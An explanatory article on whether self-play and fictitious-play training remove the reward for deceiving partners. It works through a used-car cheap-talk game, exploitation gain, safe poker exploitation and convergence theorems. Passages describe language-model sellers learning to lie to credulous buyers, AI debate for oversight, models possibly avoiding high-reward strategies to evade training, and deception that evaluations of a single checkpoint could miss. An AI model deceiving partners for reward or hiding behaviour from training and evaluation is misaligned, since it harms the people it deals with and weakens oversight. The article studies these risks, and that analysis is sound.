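# Self-play and population training as a check on the profit from misleading partners

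## The argument that trained partners stop rewarding deception

Self-play and population training are ways of training an artificial agent by having it interact with other agents that are learning at the same time. Both are forms of reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries things out and training strengthens whatever earned more reward. Agents trained this way have outplayed human experts at Go, chess and poker. The methods also matter for agents that talk, because an agent rewarded for results can often do better by misleading a partner that believes what it reads. According to an argument with roots in game theory, this advantage shrinks and eventually vanishes once the partner learns too.

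Suppose a company trains a language model to sell used cars by chat, negotiating with buyers, and rewards it for every deal it closes. Every car costs 8,000 dollars. Half are sound and worth 9,000 dollars to a buyer, and the other half have hidden damage and are worth 6,000. The seller has access to each car's condition. It practises on a second model, which plays the buyer, never changes, and treats whatever it reads as true. An honest seller closes a deal on half the cars, while one that calls every car sound closes a deal on all of them. Training will therefore tend to produce a seller that calls every car sound, even though no one asked it to lie.

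The company can also train the buyer, rewarding it with the value of each car minus the price. If the seller calls every car sound, a trusting buyer gains 1,000 dollars on half its purchases and loses 2,000 on the other half, an average loss of 500 dollars per car. It would do better to buy nothing, so training pushes the buyer toward that. Once the buyer stops buying, the seller gains nothing by falsely calling a car sound.

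### Speakers, listeners and equilibrium

Game theory treats the sale as a game between a *speaker*, the player who has private information and sends a message, and a *listener*, the player who reads the message and acts. Economists usually call them sender and receiver. A *policy* is a rule for what an agent does, possibly at random, in each situation; "call every car sound" is one. A *best response* is a policy that earns the most possible against the policies the others are using, and "call every car sound" is a best response to a buyer who believes everything. A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of policies, one per player, each of which is a best response to the rest. The seller who calls every car sound and the buyer who never buys form an equilibrium, since neither can do better by changing alone. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning*,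 write the condition as

uᵢ(πᵢ\*, π₋ᵢ\*) ≥ uᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ\*) for every player i and every policy πᵢ,

where πᵢ\* is player i's policy, π₋ᵢ\* stands for the policies of everyone else, and uᵢ is the payoff to player i. They also define an approximate version, in which nobody could gain more than a small amount ε by switching. That is the version to keep in mind for trained agents, which come near an equilibrium at best.

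In a *zero-sum game*, the payoffs always add up to zero, as in poker, where one player's winnings are the others' losses. In a *mixed-motive game*, the players' interests partly agree and partly conflict. The car sale is a mixed-motive game because both sides gain from the sale of a sound car, but only the seller gains from the sale of a damaged one.

*Cheap talk* is "costless, nonbinding, nonverifiable communication" (Farrell, 1987, *Cheap Talk, Coordination, and Entry*). Typing "this car is sound" costs the seller nothing, and the buyer cannot check it before paying. A *credulous partner* believes such messages and does not adjust to how often they are false. The untrained buyer is credulous, and so is the model listener in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (2025). That listener updates its beliefs using an assumed model of how the speaker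 talks, and it ends up believing each stated fact with probability 1 − ε, which is almost certainty. The update formula has no term for how many earlier statements turned out false. Credulity is not a mistake against an honest seller, because the credulous buyer then makes 500 dollars per car on average and no sceptical buyer can make more.

*Self-play* trains an agent against its current self or copies of its past selves, as when one model plays both seller and buyer. *Population training*, or league training, trains several agents against one another. For example, the company might pair ten sellers with ten buyers at random and assign two of the buyers to find claims that sellers get away with. In *fictitious play*, an older procedure, each player repeatedly chooses a best response to the average of the others' past play.

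### The four premises

With these terms the argument runs as follows.

1. Misleading a listener pays only when the listener believes more than the message warrants.
2. A listener that learns from its own outcomes earns less when it believes too much, so training pushes it to believe only what the speaker's habits warrant.
3. Training speaker and listener together brings them to an equilibrium, or near one.
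4. At an equilibrium no speaker profits by misleading.

Therefore, once training has gone far enough, rewarding agents for outcomes no longer selects for deception.

The conclusion is only that the reward stops favoring lies, which leaves open whether anything favors honesty. In the car market, the seller may go on calling every car sound forever, because false claims and true ones now earn the same.

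There are two main replies. The first is that misrepresentation can persist in equilibrium. If only one car in five were damaged, a buyer could do no better than to buy every car described as sound, even knowing that sellers describe all their cars this way, so sellers would continue to sell damaged cars by lying. The second is that training may never reach an equilibrium, because it stops early, cycles between strategies, or pairs the agent with partners that do not learn.

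The premises that the two replies attack are not equally strong. Sobel's *Lying and Deception in Games* (2019) firmly supports part of the first. Sobel counts a message as deceptive when it leaves the listener with beliefs further from the truth than another available message would have, so a listener who ignores messages cannot be deceived. This shows that deception needs a listener who can be influenced, but the premise is that it needs a listener who believes too much. A listener who knows exactly how often sellers lie, and discounts their claims accordingly, does not believe too much but may still form a false belief about a particular car.

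The second premise is close to common sense. Farrell and Rabin (1996) point out in *Cheap Talk* that a misinformed listener will do something that does not serve its own interests. Training on those interests will penalise the listener for this, provided the reward reflects the harm. A buyer rewarded for pleasant conversations, or for closing deals by a deadline, learns nothing from a car that breaks down later.

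The listener also gains less from learning than one might hope, as a hiring example from Farrell and Rabin shows. An applicant, Sally, wants a demanding job whether or not she has the ability for it. The employer earns 1 from putting an able applicant in the demanding job, 3 from putting a less able one in the undemanding job, and nothing from a mismatch, and thinks both kinds of applicant are equally likely. An employer who believes every claim of high ability gives everybody the demanding job and averages 0.5. One who ignores the claims and offers only the undemanding job averages 1.5. Learning to ignore the claims would triple the employer's payoff, but the employer would average 2 if applicants were honest. Game theorists call the result a *babbling equilibrium*, in which messages carry no information and the listener ignores them, so neither a false claim of ability nor a true one helps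 an applicant get the demanding job.

This problem does not arise when the two sides' interests agree. In another version of the example, Sally enjoys the demanding job only if she is able, so a mistake by the employer also hurts her. The employer has no reason to doubt her because she has no reason to lie. The argument about training is needed only where the two sides sometimes want different things.

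The third premise, about learning, is the shakiest of the four. Zhang and colleagues note that computing a Nash equilibrium is generally intractable in complex games, and that self-play can settle on policies that are not the best available. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a survey of risks from interactions between AI agents, adds that many convergence results assume the other agents learn in the same or nearly the same way, which is unrealistic in practice. A seller trained against one kind of learning buyer may later meet a quite different kind, or a person.

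Much of the fourth premise's appeal is that a listener at equilibrium correctly predicts how the speaker will behave. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) explains that each policy is a best response to the others, so it implicitly contains a correct prediction of what the others will do. In some games, this is enough to make talk useless. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4*, lists two cases in which every equilibrium is uninformative: zero-sum games, and games in which the speaker always wants the same action from the listener, as the car seller does.

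Equilibrium guarantees that no player can gain by switching to another policy, but not that an honest policy would have earned the speaker just as much against the same listener. The premise holds when the listener ignores all messages, because honesty and deception then earn the same. When the listener still acts on some messages, deception can earn more, which is how the seller in the market with few damaged cars keeps its profit.

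### Who has made the argument

No single author states all four premises together as a claim about ordinary conversation partners. The argument combines known results, and some of the works it draws on do not reach its conclusion. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* treats the incentive to deceive as the fundamental problem for communication under mixed motives. It discusses remedies such as costly signals (which are not worth faking), cryptography, and mechanism design (writing rules that make honesty the better strategy), but not training the listener until it stops believing lies.

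*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* has material for both sides. It describes agents that exploit each other's weaknesses and so force each other to fix them, roughly as the second and third premises predict. It also cites work by Wang and Wellman (2020) on spoofing, a tactic for misleading other traders in a financial market. A spoofer could adapt to evade successively better detectors, but the adapted spoofing was less effective. The profit from deception seems to have shrunk under pressure, though the pressure came from detectors rather than trained partners, and the survey does not rule out cleverer tactics later. But the survey also warns that competitive training may select for deception, and it reports that an agent built by Blumenkamp and Prorok (2021) learned to manipulate others through a shared communication channel.

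An early version of this argument that models a whole population comes from economics. *Lying for Strategic Advantage* (Crawford, 2001) models a speaker who announces one of two moves in a zero-sum game and may then make the other, much as the Allies feinted at Calais before landing in Normandy. Some players are simple. Simple speakers always lie or always tell the truth, and simple listeners always believe the message or always assume its opposite. Sophisticated players choose a best response to the whole mix. When they are rare, they earn more than the simple players, partly because they can choose whom to fool. When they are common in both roles, their policies cancel the gains from fooling anyone. If a surprise attack at Calais is worth 1.4 and one at Normandy is worth 1, then liars, truth-tellers and sophisticated speakers all average about 0.58. Crawford suggests that the sophisticated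 share would grow until the population is at or near this point. Credulous listeners still survive there, but lying to them earns no more than telling the truth.

The closest proposal in AI research is debate, a method for supervising systems that know more than their supervisors. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) propose using self-play to train two agents to argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge in a zero-sum game. Their central claim is that in such a game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If so, they hope that both agents will try to tell the truth in every Nash equilibrium and that self-play can find an approximate equilibrium. They also note that agents could learn to be honest, forget how to defend against dishonesty, and then lose to the next dishonest opponent. In this design the trained opponent provides the scepticism, and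 the plan does not depend on the human judge learning to disbelieve.

Later work on debate also relies on equilibrium but sets a stricter standard. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) counts a set of debate rules as successful only if every equilibrium of the resulting game leads the answering agent to answer almost all questions correctly.

The closest published match to the full argument is a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) describe an AI research agent that learns through debate. The aim is for the models to converge toward equilibrium and "therefore towards honesty". Two of the claims the case must defend correspond to the third and fourth premises: that training has reached an approximate equilibrium, and that in such equilibria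 the system makes mistakes in at most a small fraction of cases. But Buhl and colleagues can choose the game's rules and rewards so that no dishonest answer scores higher than an honest one, whereas a company that pays its agent per car sold has not designed its incentives this way.

Buhl and colleagues do not think their sketch can yet support a strong argument that a system is safe. Such an argument needs human judgments that reliably reward correct answers, and debate rules that prevent a debater from winning with a false argument whose flaw is too hard to find. It also needs evidence that the models are not avoiding high-reward strategies to keep training from reinforcing them, and Buhl and colleagues say they do not currently know how to get this evidence.

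## What a credulous partner is worth

The argument predicts that the profit from misleading a partner shrinks as the partner learns. Testing that prediction takes a measure of the profit. Let U(s, b) be the speaker's average payoff when the speaker follows message policy s and the listener follows policy b, and let h be the policy of honest reporting. The *exploitation gain* against that listener is

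G(b) = [max over s of U(s, b)] − U(h, b),

the payoff from the speaker's best message policy minus the payoff from honesty. It cannot be negative, because honesty is one of the policies the speaker can choose. When it is zero, no lie pays better than the truth.

Both terms hold the listener fixed, so G leaves out the benefit of any extra trust an honest speaker might earn in the long run. This omission is appropriate for studying training, because a learning algorithm reinforces whatever behavior earns more reward with the agent's current partners.

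### The sale game

In a simpler version of the used-car sale, an item is good with probability 0.4. The seller sees whether it is good and then says "good" or "bad". The buyer gets 1 for buying a good item, −1 for buying a bad one and 0 for declining. The seller gets 1 for any sale. This is a cheap-talk game of the standard form described in *Algorithmic Cheap Talk* (Babichenko, Talgam-Cohen and colleagues, 2024), in which the state of the world (here, the item's quality) and the listener's action together determine both players' payoffs.

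A credulous buyer buys whenever the seller says "good". An honest seller then sells 40 percent of the items, and the seller and buyer each earn 0.4 on average. A seller who always says "good" sells everything and earns 1, the most any seller could earn. The exploitation gain is therefore 1 − 0.4 = 0.6, and the buyer's average falls to 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × (−1) = −0.2.

A buyer who best-responds to this seller declines, as the trained car buyer did, because buying would give an average payoff of −0.2. The seller then earns 0 under every message policy, so the exploitation gain is 0.

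Honest trade disappears as well. When the seller was honest and the buyer believed the seller, together they earned 0.8. Lying to the credulous buyer moved 0.6 from the buyer to the seller but left the total at 0.8 (1 − 0.2), because when a bad item is sold, the seller gains 1 and the buyer loses 1. The total falls to zero when the buyer learns to stop buying, which raises the buyer's payoff by 0.2 and lowers the seller's by 1. An honest seller who joins this market later sells nothing either.

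If only a share t of buyers are credulous and the rest never buy, the exploitation gain is 0.6t. With one credulous buyer in a thousand, lying earns 0.0006 more per item than honesty. That incentive is weak, but nothing in this game offsets it unless lying itself reduces the seller's payoff.

### How exploitability differs

*Exploitability* describes a pair of policies, where exploitation gain describes a listener. It adds the amount the speaker could gain by switching to a best response to the amount the listener could gain by doing the same. With V for the listener's average payoff,

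E(s, b) = [max over s′ of U(s′, b) − U(s, b)] + [max over b′ of V(s, b′) − V(s, b)].

Poker researchers usually apply the word "exploitability" to one player's policy. In a zero-sum game, each player has a fixed average payoff at equilibrium, called the value of the game. *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies* (Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling, 2007) defines a policy's exploitability as the furthest an opponent can push its average payoff below that value. Adding the two players' exploitabilities gives E.

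In the sale game the two measures often disagree.

| Seller | Buyer | Seller earns | Buyer earns | Exploitation gain | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | Credulous | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Always says "good" | Credulous | 1 | −0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Always says "good" | Never buys | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Honest | Never buys | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |

If a company trains an initially honest seller against a fixed, credulous buyer, exploitability falls from 0.6 to 0.2 as the seller learns to lie, because the seller can no longer gain by switching strategies. The exploitation gain stays at 0.6. An evaluator who measured only exploitability would therefore record progress toward equilibrium while the seller was learning to deceive.

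A player can still gain by lying when exploitability is zero, as the market with few damaged cars showed. If four in five items in the sale game were good, the equilibrium in which the buyer believes a seller who always says "good" would have an exploitation gain of 0.2.

### The listener's guarantee

A listener that learns to best-respond to the speaker's actual policy does at least as well on average as it would by ignoring all messages.

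To prove this, let a₀ be the best action for a listener who hears nothing. After hearing a message m, a best-responding listener takes the action with the highest expected payoff given m. Since a₀ is still available, that payoff is at least what a₀ would earn given m. Averaging over the messages, weighted by how often the speaker sends each one, gives

Σₘ P(m) · [max over a of E(v(a) | m)] ≥ Σₘ P(m) · E(v(a₀) | m) = E(v(a₀)),

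where v(a) is the listener's payoff from action a. The last term is the payoff from ignoring messages. The proof assumes nothing about the speaker's motives, so it covers honest, selfish and malicious speakers alike.

In the sale game, a buyer who ignores messages earns 0. If a seller describes every good item truthfully and lies about a share q of the bad ones, a buyer who buys whenever the seller says "good" averages 0.4 − 0.6q. This stays positive until the seller lies about two thirds of the bad items, and up to that point a best-responding buyer behaves like a credulous one. Beyond it, the best-responding buyer stops buying and earns 0, while the credulous buyer's average falls toward −0.2 as q approaches 1.

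The guarantee also implies that no trade occurs at any equilibrium of this game. At an equilibrium, the seller sends only the messages most likely to produce a sale, whatever the item's quality. The buyer therefore buys good and bad items with the same probability, t, and earns −0.2t on average. The buyer is guaranteed an average of at least 0, so t must be 0.

Other games do have equilibria in which the listener earns more than it would by ignoring messages. But Babichenko and colleagues prove that deciding whether a cheap-talk game has such an equilibrium is NP-complete, so probably no algorithm can do it quickly for every large game. A babbling equilibrium, by contrast, always exists and is trivial to find.

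The guarantee applies to the average payoff, so individual purchases can still go badly. Against a seller who lies about half of the bad items, the best-responding buyer keeps buying and averages 0.1 per item offered. But three of every seven items it buys are bad, and it would have done better to ignore the seller and decline each of those.

A listener can also profit from messages that are often false. In an example from Babichenko and colleagues, the state is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the listener bets on one of them, boldly or cautiously. With a bold bet, the listener earns 3 if it is right and loses 5 if it is wrong. With a cautious bet, the listener earns 2 or loses 2. The speaker earns 2 when a cautious bet is right and 3 when a bold bet is wrong, but loses 1 when a bold bet is right and 2 when a cautious bet is wrong. If the speaker always told the truth, the listener would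 always bet boldly, and the speaker would lose 1 every time.

In the equilibrium that is best for the speaker, the speaker names the true state three times in four. The listener bets on whichever state the speaker names and tosses a coin to decide whether to bet boldly. The listener averages 1, compared with 0 if it ignored the speaker. The speaker averages 0.5 whichever message it sends, so the exploitation gain is zero even though one message in four is false.

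Training also prepares a listener only for the mix of speakers it met. Suppose nine sellers in ten were honest, one in ten always said "good", and the buyer could not tell them apart. The buyer's best response would be to trust everyone, which would earn an average of 0.34 per item despite losing 0.2 per item to the liars. If the liars later took over the market, the same buyer would lose 0.2 on every item until it learned again. A single seller could cause much the same loss by being honest while the buyer was learning and then starting to lie.

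Higher stakes cause similar trouble. A buyer that has learned to buy from a seller who lies about half of the bad items averages 0.1 when each bad purchase brings a loss of 1. If the loss is 10 instead, the same habit averages 0.4 − 0.3 × 10 = −2.6. With a loss that large, the buyer should stop buying once the seller lies about more than one in fifteen bad items.

### Safe exploitation

A listener rarely knows the speaker's policy and has to work from an estimate. Damer and Gini warn in *Safely Using Predictions in General-Sum Normal Form Games* that a best response to an inaccurate prediction can be exploited. In their method, an agent weighs its confidence in the prediction against the risk it will tolerate.

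Most research on this trade-off concerns two-player zero-sum games, especially poker. An equilibrium policy earns at least the value of the game against any opponent but earns less than it could against a weak one. A best response to the weak opponent earns the most against that opponent but may do badly against others.

Johanson and colleagues measured both effects in two-player limit Texas Hold'em. They counted winnings in thousandths of a small bet per hand, a scale on which a player who folds every hand loses 750. A policy close to equilibrium beat A60, a failed earlier program with large weaknesses, by 93. An approximate best response to A60, which they built from a record of its play, beat it by 2,170. The same approximate best response lost to all seven other programs they tried, by between 305 and 701.

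Even a small error in the model of the opponent substantially reduced the winning margin. Two of the programs, S1239 and S1399, came from the same algorithm and differed only in how long it had run. The best response to S1239 beat it by 106, while the best response to S1399 beat S1239 by only 75.

As a compromise, Johanson and colleagues proposed the *restricted Nash response*. The player imagines an opponent who follows the model with probability p and otherwise plays as well as possible, then finds an equilibrium of that game. At p = 0 the result is an ordinary equilibrium policy, and at p = 1 it is a best response to the model. They prove that for any p above zero, no policy that is equally or less exploitable earns more against the model.

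When p is below 1, a restricted response in the imagined game scores p times its result against the model plus (1 − p) times its worst-case result. Another policy with equal or lower exploitability does at least as well in the worst case. If it also did better against the model, its total score would be higher, and the restricted response would not have been the best choice.

In the experiments, giving up a little profit greatly reduced risk. A restricted response aimed at A60, with exploitability of about 100 in a simplified version of the game, beat A60 by 582. It lost to four of the other seven programs, but never by more than 45. Johanson and colleagues also built a player that switched among four counter-policies during a match. When these were restricted responses, the player won more than the near-equilibrium policy did against two competition programs not used in its design. It did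 poorly against the same programs when the counter-policies were best responses.

An agent rewarded only for its winnings against A60 has no reason to accept 582 when it could win 2,170. Caution comes from a designer who expects the agent to face other opponents, or from training that includes them.

The buyer in the sale game also has to choose between safety and profit. It earns 0 if it never buys. Buying whenever the seller says "good" lets it profit from honest sellers but risks a loss to liars. If the seller is honest with probability p and otherwise says whatever sells, trusting the seller earns an average of 0.4p − 0.2(1 − p), which is positive when p is above one third.

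In poker, a player who bluffs too often to exploit a timid opponent can lose heavily to a bolder one. A seller that tells a cheap-talk lie in a single sale takes no comparable risk. Always saying "good" earns the most against a credulous buyer and does no worse than honesty against one who never buys. A seller that avoids being exploited may therefore still deceive.

Poker players who repeat a game can sometimes exploit an opponent without risking the value of the game. Ganzfried and Sandholm once conjectured that this was impossible, then disproved their own conjecture. *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies* (Jeary and Turrini, 2023) describes the method that Ganzfried and Sandholm introduced in *Safe Opponent Exploitation* (2015). The method relies on *gifts*, which an opponent gives by playing a policy that is not a best response to one of the player's equilibrium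 policies. The player keeps a running total of its gains from gifts. In one version, the player switches to a best response against its model of the opponent only when that response's exploitability is no larger than the total. The player then risks only what it has already gained, even if the model is wrong.

In some games, such as rock-paper-scissors, an opponent cannot give a player any gifts. The equilibrium policy in rock-paper-scissors is to choose at random, and every reply to it breaks even, so a player can never build up a reserve. The buyer in the sale game has the same problem if the payoff it must protect is 0. While it never buys, it gains nothing from any seller, so it cannot begin to trust without risking a loss. If it buys a share t of the items that sellers call good, it earns 0.4t per item from honest sellers and loses 0.2t per item to sellers who always say "good". It would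 lose 0.6t per item to a malicious seller who called only the bad items good.

In *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits*, Li and Huang (2026) make that acceptable risk an explicit budget for a poker agent. The agent starts from equilibrium and waits for statistical evidence that its opponent is deviating. It then computes a restricted response and plays it only if the loss against the worst possible opponent would be within the budget. A wrong model of the opponent can therefore reduce the agent's profit but cannot push its expected loss over the limit.

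Li and Huang tested the agent on Leduc hold'em, a very small form of poker. Against one opponent with many slight weaknesses, a restricted response with p = 0.5 captured 46 percent of the best response's extra profit with 6 percent of its exploitability. Alternating at random between the equilibrium policy and a best response was far riskier, with an exploitability of 2.04 compared with 0.15 for their agent, given the same model of the opponent. Slight weaknesses were also hard to confirm. A simpler agent that waited for clear proof before exploiting an opponent never exploited any of the 12 opponents of this kind.

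These methods need a reference point for measuring losses, and an exact equilibrium is often unavailable. Jeary and Turrini measure losses from the worst-case payoff of the policy the agent started with. *Safe and Robust Subgame Exploitation in Imperfect Information Games* (2024) also measures safety against a starting policy. That removes the need for an exact equilibrium, but designers must still estimate the worst case. Li and Huang can compute it exactly because their games are small enough to search completely. In an open-ended negotiation, designers would have to look for it another way, such as by training an opponent to find the agent's weaknesses.

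## How self-play and fictitious play approach equilibrium

The buyer's best responses in the sale game were easy to work out on paper, but a learning agent has to find them by trial and error while its partner is also changing. Whether this learning reaches an equilibrium depends largely on whether each agent learns to beat its partner's latest policy or its partner's whole history of policies.

### Chasing the latest opponent

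In plain self-play, the current policy plays many games against a copy of itself, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes the moves that earned more reward more likely. The updated policy then replaces the old one on both sides, and the process repeats.

In rock-paper-scissors the loop can cycle forever. Suppose each pass continues until the agent has found a best response to the latest policy. An agent that begins by always playing rock learns to play paper, then scissors, then rock again on the third pass. Each of these policies loses every game to an opponent who knows it.

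Taking smaller steps does not solve the problem. Suppose two copies of the same policy raise each move's probability in proportion to how much better than average the move does. If the steps are infinitesimal, the product of the three probabilities never changes. An agent that starts at 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4 has a product of 1/32. At the equilibrium, where each move has probability 1/3, the product is 1/27, so the agent circles the equilibrium without reaching it.

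Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2017), in *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning*, studied zero-sum games that have an equilibrium in which every player uses every move. They proved that under a broad family of learning rules, the policies keep returning arbitrarily close to where they began, from almost any starting point. Savcı (2026) notes in *GARIP* that the policies can also spiral outward when the learning steps are of ordinary size.

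Go and chess avoid this trouble because both players see the whole board and have no need to be unpredictable. Heinrich and Silver (2016) write in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Self-Play in Imperfect-Information Games* that repeated best responses reach an equilibrium in finite two-player zero-sum games of this kind. Their poker experiments suggest that the same procedure can fail when players hold private information, as a speaker does in any game where misleading someone is possible. The success of self-play at Go is therefore weak evidence that it will work for conversation.

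The sale game can also cycle. Once the buyer has learned to stop buying, the seller earns nothing whatever it says. If the seller then drifts back to honesty, the buyer trusts it again and lying becomes profitable again, so the exploitation gain keeps moving between 0.6 and 0. If the seller keeps lying instead, play stays at the equilibrium without trade.

### Averaging over past opponents

George Brown, a mathematician at the RAND Corporation, described fictitious play in a 1949 report and published it in 1951. Each player keeps a record of the other's moves and best-responds to their frequencies. If yₜ is the opponent's move in round t and ȳₜ is the average of its moves so far, the player's next move and the new average are

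xₜ₊₁ = a best response to ȳₜ,

ȳₜ₊₁ = ȳₜ + (yₜ₊₁ − ȳₜ) / (t + 1).

Because the update divides by t + 1, each new move has less influence than the one before. A single unexpected move can change a player's mind after ten rounds, but it has almost no effect after ten thousand.

*Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play* (Wang, 2025) gives the exact course of play in rock-paper-scissors when both players start with rock and break ties in a fixed order. They play rock once, paper three times, scissors five times, rock seven times, and so on, each streak two rounds longer than the last. The streaks lengthen because a longer record of past play takes longer to outweigh, but each one makes up a smaller share of all rounds played, so the averages settle.

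After 900 rounds, each player has played rock 280 times, paper 300 times and scissors 320 times. The exploitability of their average strategies is then 0.044, down from 0.44 after nine rounds. It is ten times smaller after a hundred times as many rounds, so it falls in proportion to 1/√t. But the players are no closer to randomising. Each has just played scissors 59 times in a row, and an opponent who noticed could win every round.

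### What the theorems guarantee

Robinson (1951) proved in *An Iterative Method of Solving a Game* that this convergence happens in every two-player zero-sum game with finitely many moves. The exploitability of the players' average strategies tends to zero however they break ties, and whether they update at the same time or in turn.

The proof is by induction on the size of the game. If some move is never a best response during a long stretch of play, the players are in effect playing a smaller game without that move, for which the theorem already holds. If every move is a best response at some point in the stretch, each move's running score was recently level with the best, so the scores cannot have drifted far apart. In both cases, the gap between what the players could have earned and what the game is worth grows more slowly than the number of rounds.

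The theorem does not extend to all mixed-motive games. *Some Topics in Two-Person Games* (Shapley, 1963) describes a variant of rock-paper-scissors in which fictitious play never converges. In a common version, both players get 0 if they choose the same move. Otherwise, one gets 2 and the other gets 1. The only equilibrium is for both to choose at random, which earns each 1 on average.

Under fictitious play, the players can instead move through the six outcomes in which somebody gets 2. Whoever is getting 1 eventually switches to a move that earns 2, which leaves the other player with 1. The players stay at each outcome about two and a half times as long as at the one before, so the latest outcome always makes up a large share of the record and the averages keep swinging. Together the players earn 3 per round, instead of the 2 they would earn at equilibrium.

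Some other classes of game do have convergence guarantees. *Do Not Discretize, Optimize* (2026) lists results for games with two moves per player (under a particular tie-breaking rule) and for potential games, in which a single function tracks every player's incentive to switch. But Foster and Young's *On the Nonconvergence of Fictitious Play in Coordination Games* gives examples where players never learn to coordinate, even though they would gain from it. Players who gradually forget the past and occasionally act at random do learn to coordinate in the long run.

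Robinson's theorem also does not guarantee fast convergence. Its proof gives a bound on exploitability that shrinks as t^(−1/(m+n−2)), where m and n are the numbers of moves available to the two players. In 1959 the mathematician Samuel Karlin conjectured that the true rate was always at least as fast as the 1/√t seen in rock-paper-scissors.

Daskalakis and Pan (2014) showed in *A Counter-Example to Karlin's Strong Conjecture for Fictitious Play* that the conjecture is false if ties can be broken in the least helpful way. In their game, both players pick one of n options, and one player pays the other whenever the picks match. Exploitability can then fall as slowly as t^(−1/n). Wang found a ten-move game in which the rate is t^(−1/3) and the only tie is in the first round, so a counterexample doesn't need unhelpful tie-breaking.

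Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono (2026) extended Wang's result in *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play*. For every whole number k of at least 2, they construct a game with (k + 1)² − 5 moves per player in which exploitability falls as t^(−1/k), again with no ties after the first round. A computer proof checker has confirmed the construction.

| Result | Moves per player | Rate | Extra rounds needed to halve exploitability |
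|---|---|---|---|
| Karlin's conjecture | any number | t^(−1/2) | 4 times as many |
| Wang | 10 | t^(−1/3) | 8 times as many |
| Abernethy and colleagues, k = 8 | 76 | t^(−1/8) | 256 times as many |
| Daskalakis and Pan, worst ties | 10 | t^(−1/10) | 1,024 times as many |
| Bound from Robinson's proof | 10 | t^(−1/18) | 262,144 times as many |

These slow games are carefully constructed, and convergence may be much faster in typical games. In preliminary simulations by Daskalakis and Pan, games with random payoffs and random tie-breaking appeared to follow Karlin's rate. But Abernethy and colleagues point out that nobody has a general description of which games follow it.

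### The average and the last policy

Robinson's guarantee applies to the average of all a player's past moves. A company that trains a network by self-play normally deploys the last version, which may be as exploitable as the player who has just chosen scissors 59 times in a row.

In principle the company could deploy the average policy instead, which means choosing one past policy at random before each game and following it to the end (Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2025, *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*). The company would have to keep every past version of the network or train another network to imitate the mixture. Perolat, Munos and colleagues (2020), in *From Poincaré Recurrence to Convergence in Imperfect Information Games*, consider this a serious obstacle to using guarantees about the average policy in large games.

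The difference between the average policy and the last policy matters for deception because a speaker whose policy cycles during training may be honest at one point and deceptive at another. Its average rate of lying could match the equilibrium rate exactly while the saved version lies all the time. If the speaker is instead saved during an honest phase, evaluators who test only that version could miss the deception that occurs in other phases.

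### Fictitious play in the sale game

In the sale game it is the last policy that reaches equilibrium first, but it can take a long time. Suppose the buyer starts with a record of k bad items, all of which the seller honestly called bad. The seller then begins to call every item good. After n more bad items, the buyer estimates that the seller lies about a share

q = n / (n + k)

of bad items. As before, trusting the word "good" pays only while q is below two thirds. The lies reach that limit when n = 2k, so every honest report in the buyer's memory pays for two lies.

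With k = 100, the seller can lie about 200 bad items before the buyer stops trusting it. Since 60 percent of items are bad, this takes about 333 items. Over that period the seller makes 200 more sales than an honest seller would. The buyer loses 200 on the bad items and gains about 133 on the good ones, for a net loss of about 67.

If training stops after 300 items, about 180 of them will have been bad. Lies make up 180 of the 280 reports on bad items in the buyer's record, or 64 percent, and the buyer still buys. The company then has a seller that always lies and a buyer that always believes it, and the exploitation gain is 0.6, the same as at the start.

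The buyer's estimate of the seller gets steadily worse, but the buyer's behavior changes only when the estimate crosses the threshold. Against a single buyer of this kind, the profit from deception therefore stays constant and then vanishes, and nothing in the seller's reward would have shown that the drop was near. The profit would decline gradually across a population of buyers who started with records of different lengths.

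Once the buyer stops buying, it never starts again, because the seller keeps lying. The seller is responding to the buyer's average behavior, which still includes the early purchases. After about 3,330 items, the buyer has trusted "good" one time in ten on average, so lying to a buyer who behaved that way would still earn 0.06 more per item than honesty, although the current buyer never buys. An agent trained against the buyer's whole history would therefore still be rewarded for deception long after the buyer had learned to resist it.

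A buyer that considered only the latest 30 bad items would stop buying sooner, after 21 lies. But the seller could win it back by reporting 11 bad items honestly, and then start lying again. Because the first buyer also weighs older evidence, it is slower to protect itself but harder to win back.

The calculation assumes that the buyer eventually finds out the quality of every item, including those it declines. A buyer that learned only from its own purchases would stop collecting evidence when it stopped buying. It would be safe from the lying seller but would never discover that a later seller was honest.

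### Fictitious self-play with neural networks

Brown's procedure requires an exact best response in every round and a complete record of past play, which are impractical in a game as large as poker. Heinrich, Lanctot and Silver introduced *fictitious self-play* in 2015 to replace both with machine learning. Reinforcement learning finds an approximate best response, and supervised learning, which trains a model to imitate examples, approximates the average of past play.

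Averaging policies takes some care when a game has several steps. Suppose one past policy nearly always folds a certain hand early, while another always plays it to the end. The average policy's behavior late in that hand should then come almost entirely from the second policy. Sampling whole games from the past policies produces the right weights automatically.

Heinrich and Silver developed the idea into *neural fictitious self-play*, in which each agent has two networks, each trained from its own memory. The first network learns an approximate best response to the other players from a memory of recent games. The second learns to imitate a sample of the moves the agent made while following its best-response network, so it comes to represent the agent's average policy. In each game the agent usually plays the average policy, but with a small probability (0.1 in the experiments) it plays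 the best response. The second memory gets new moves only from these best-response games.

In tests on Leduc hold'em, the small poker game described earlier, the method's exploitability fell to 0.06, about what an exact version of fictitious play reaches after 1,000 rounds. The method depended on keeping a record of old behavior, and training diverged when the second memory kept only the most recent moves instead of a fair sample of all past moves.

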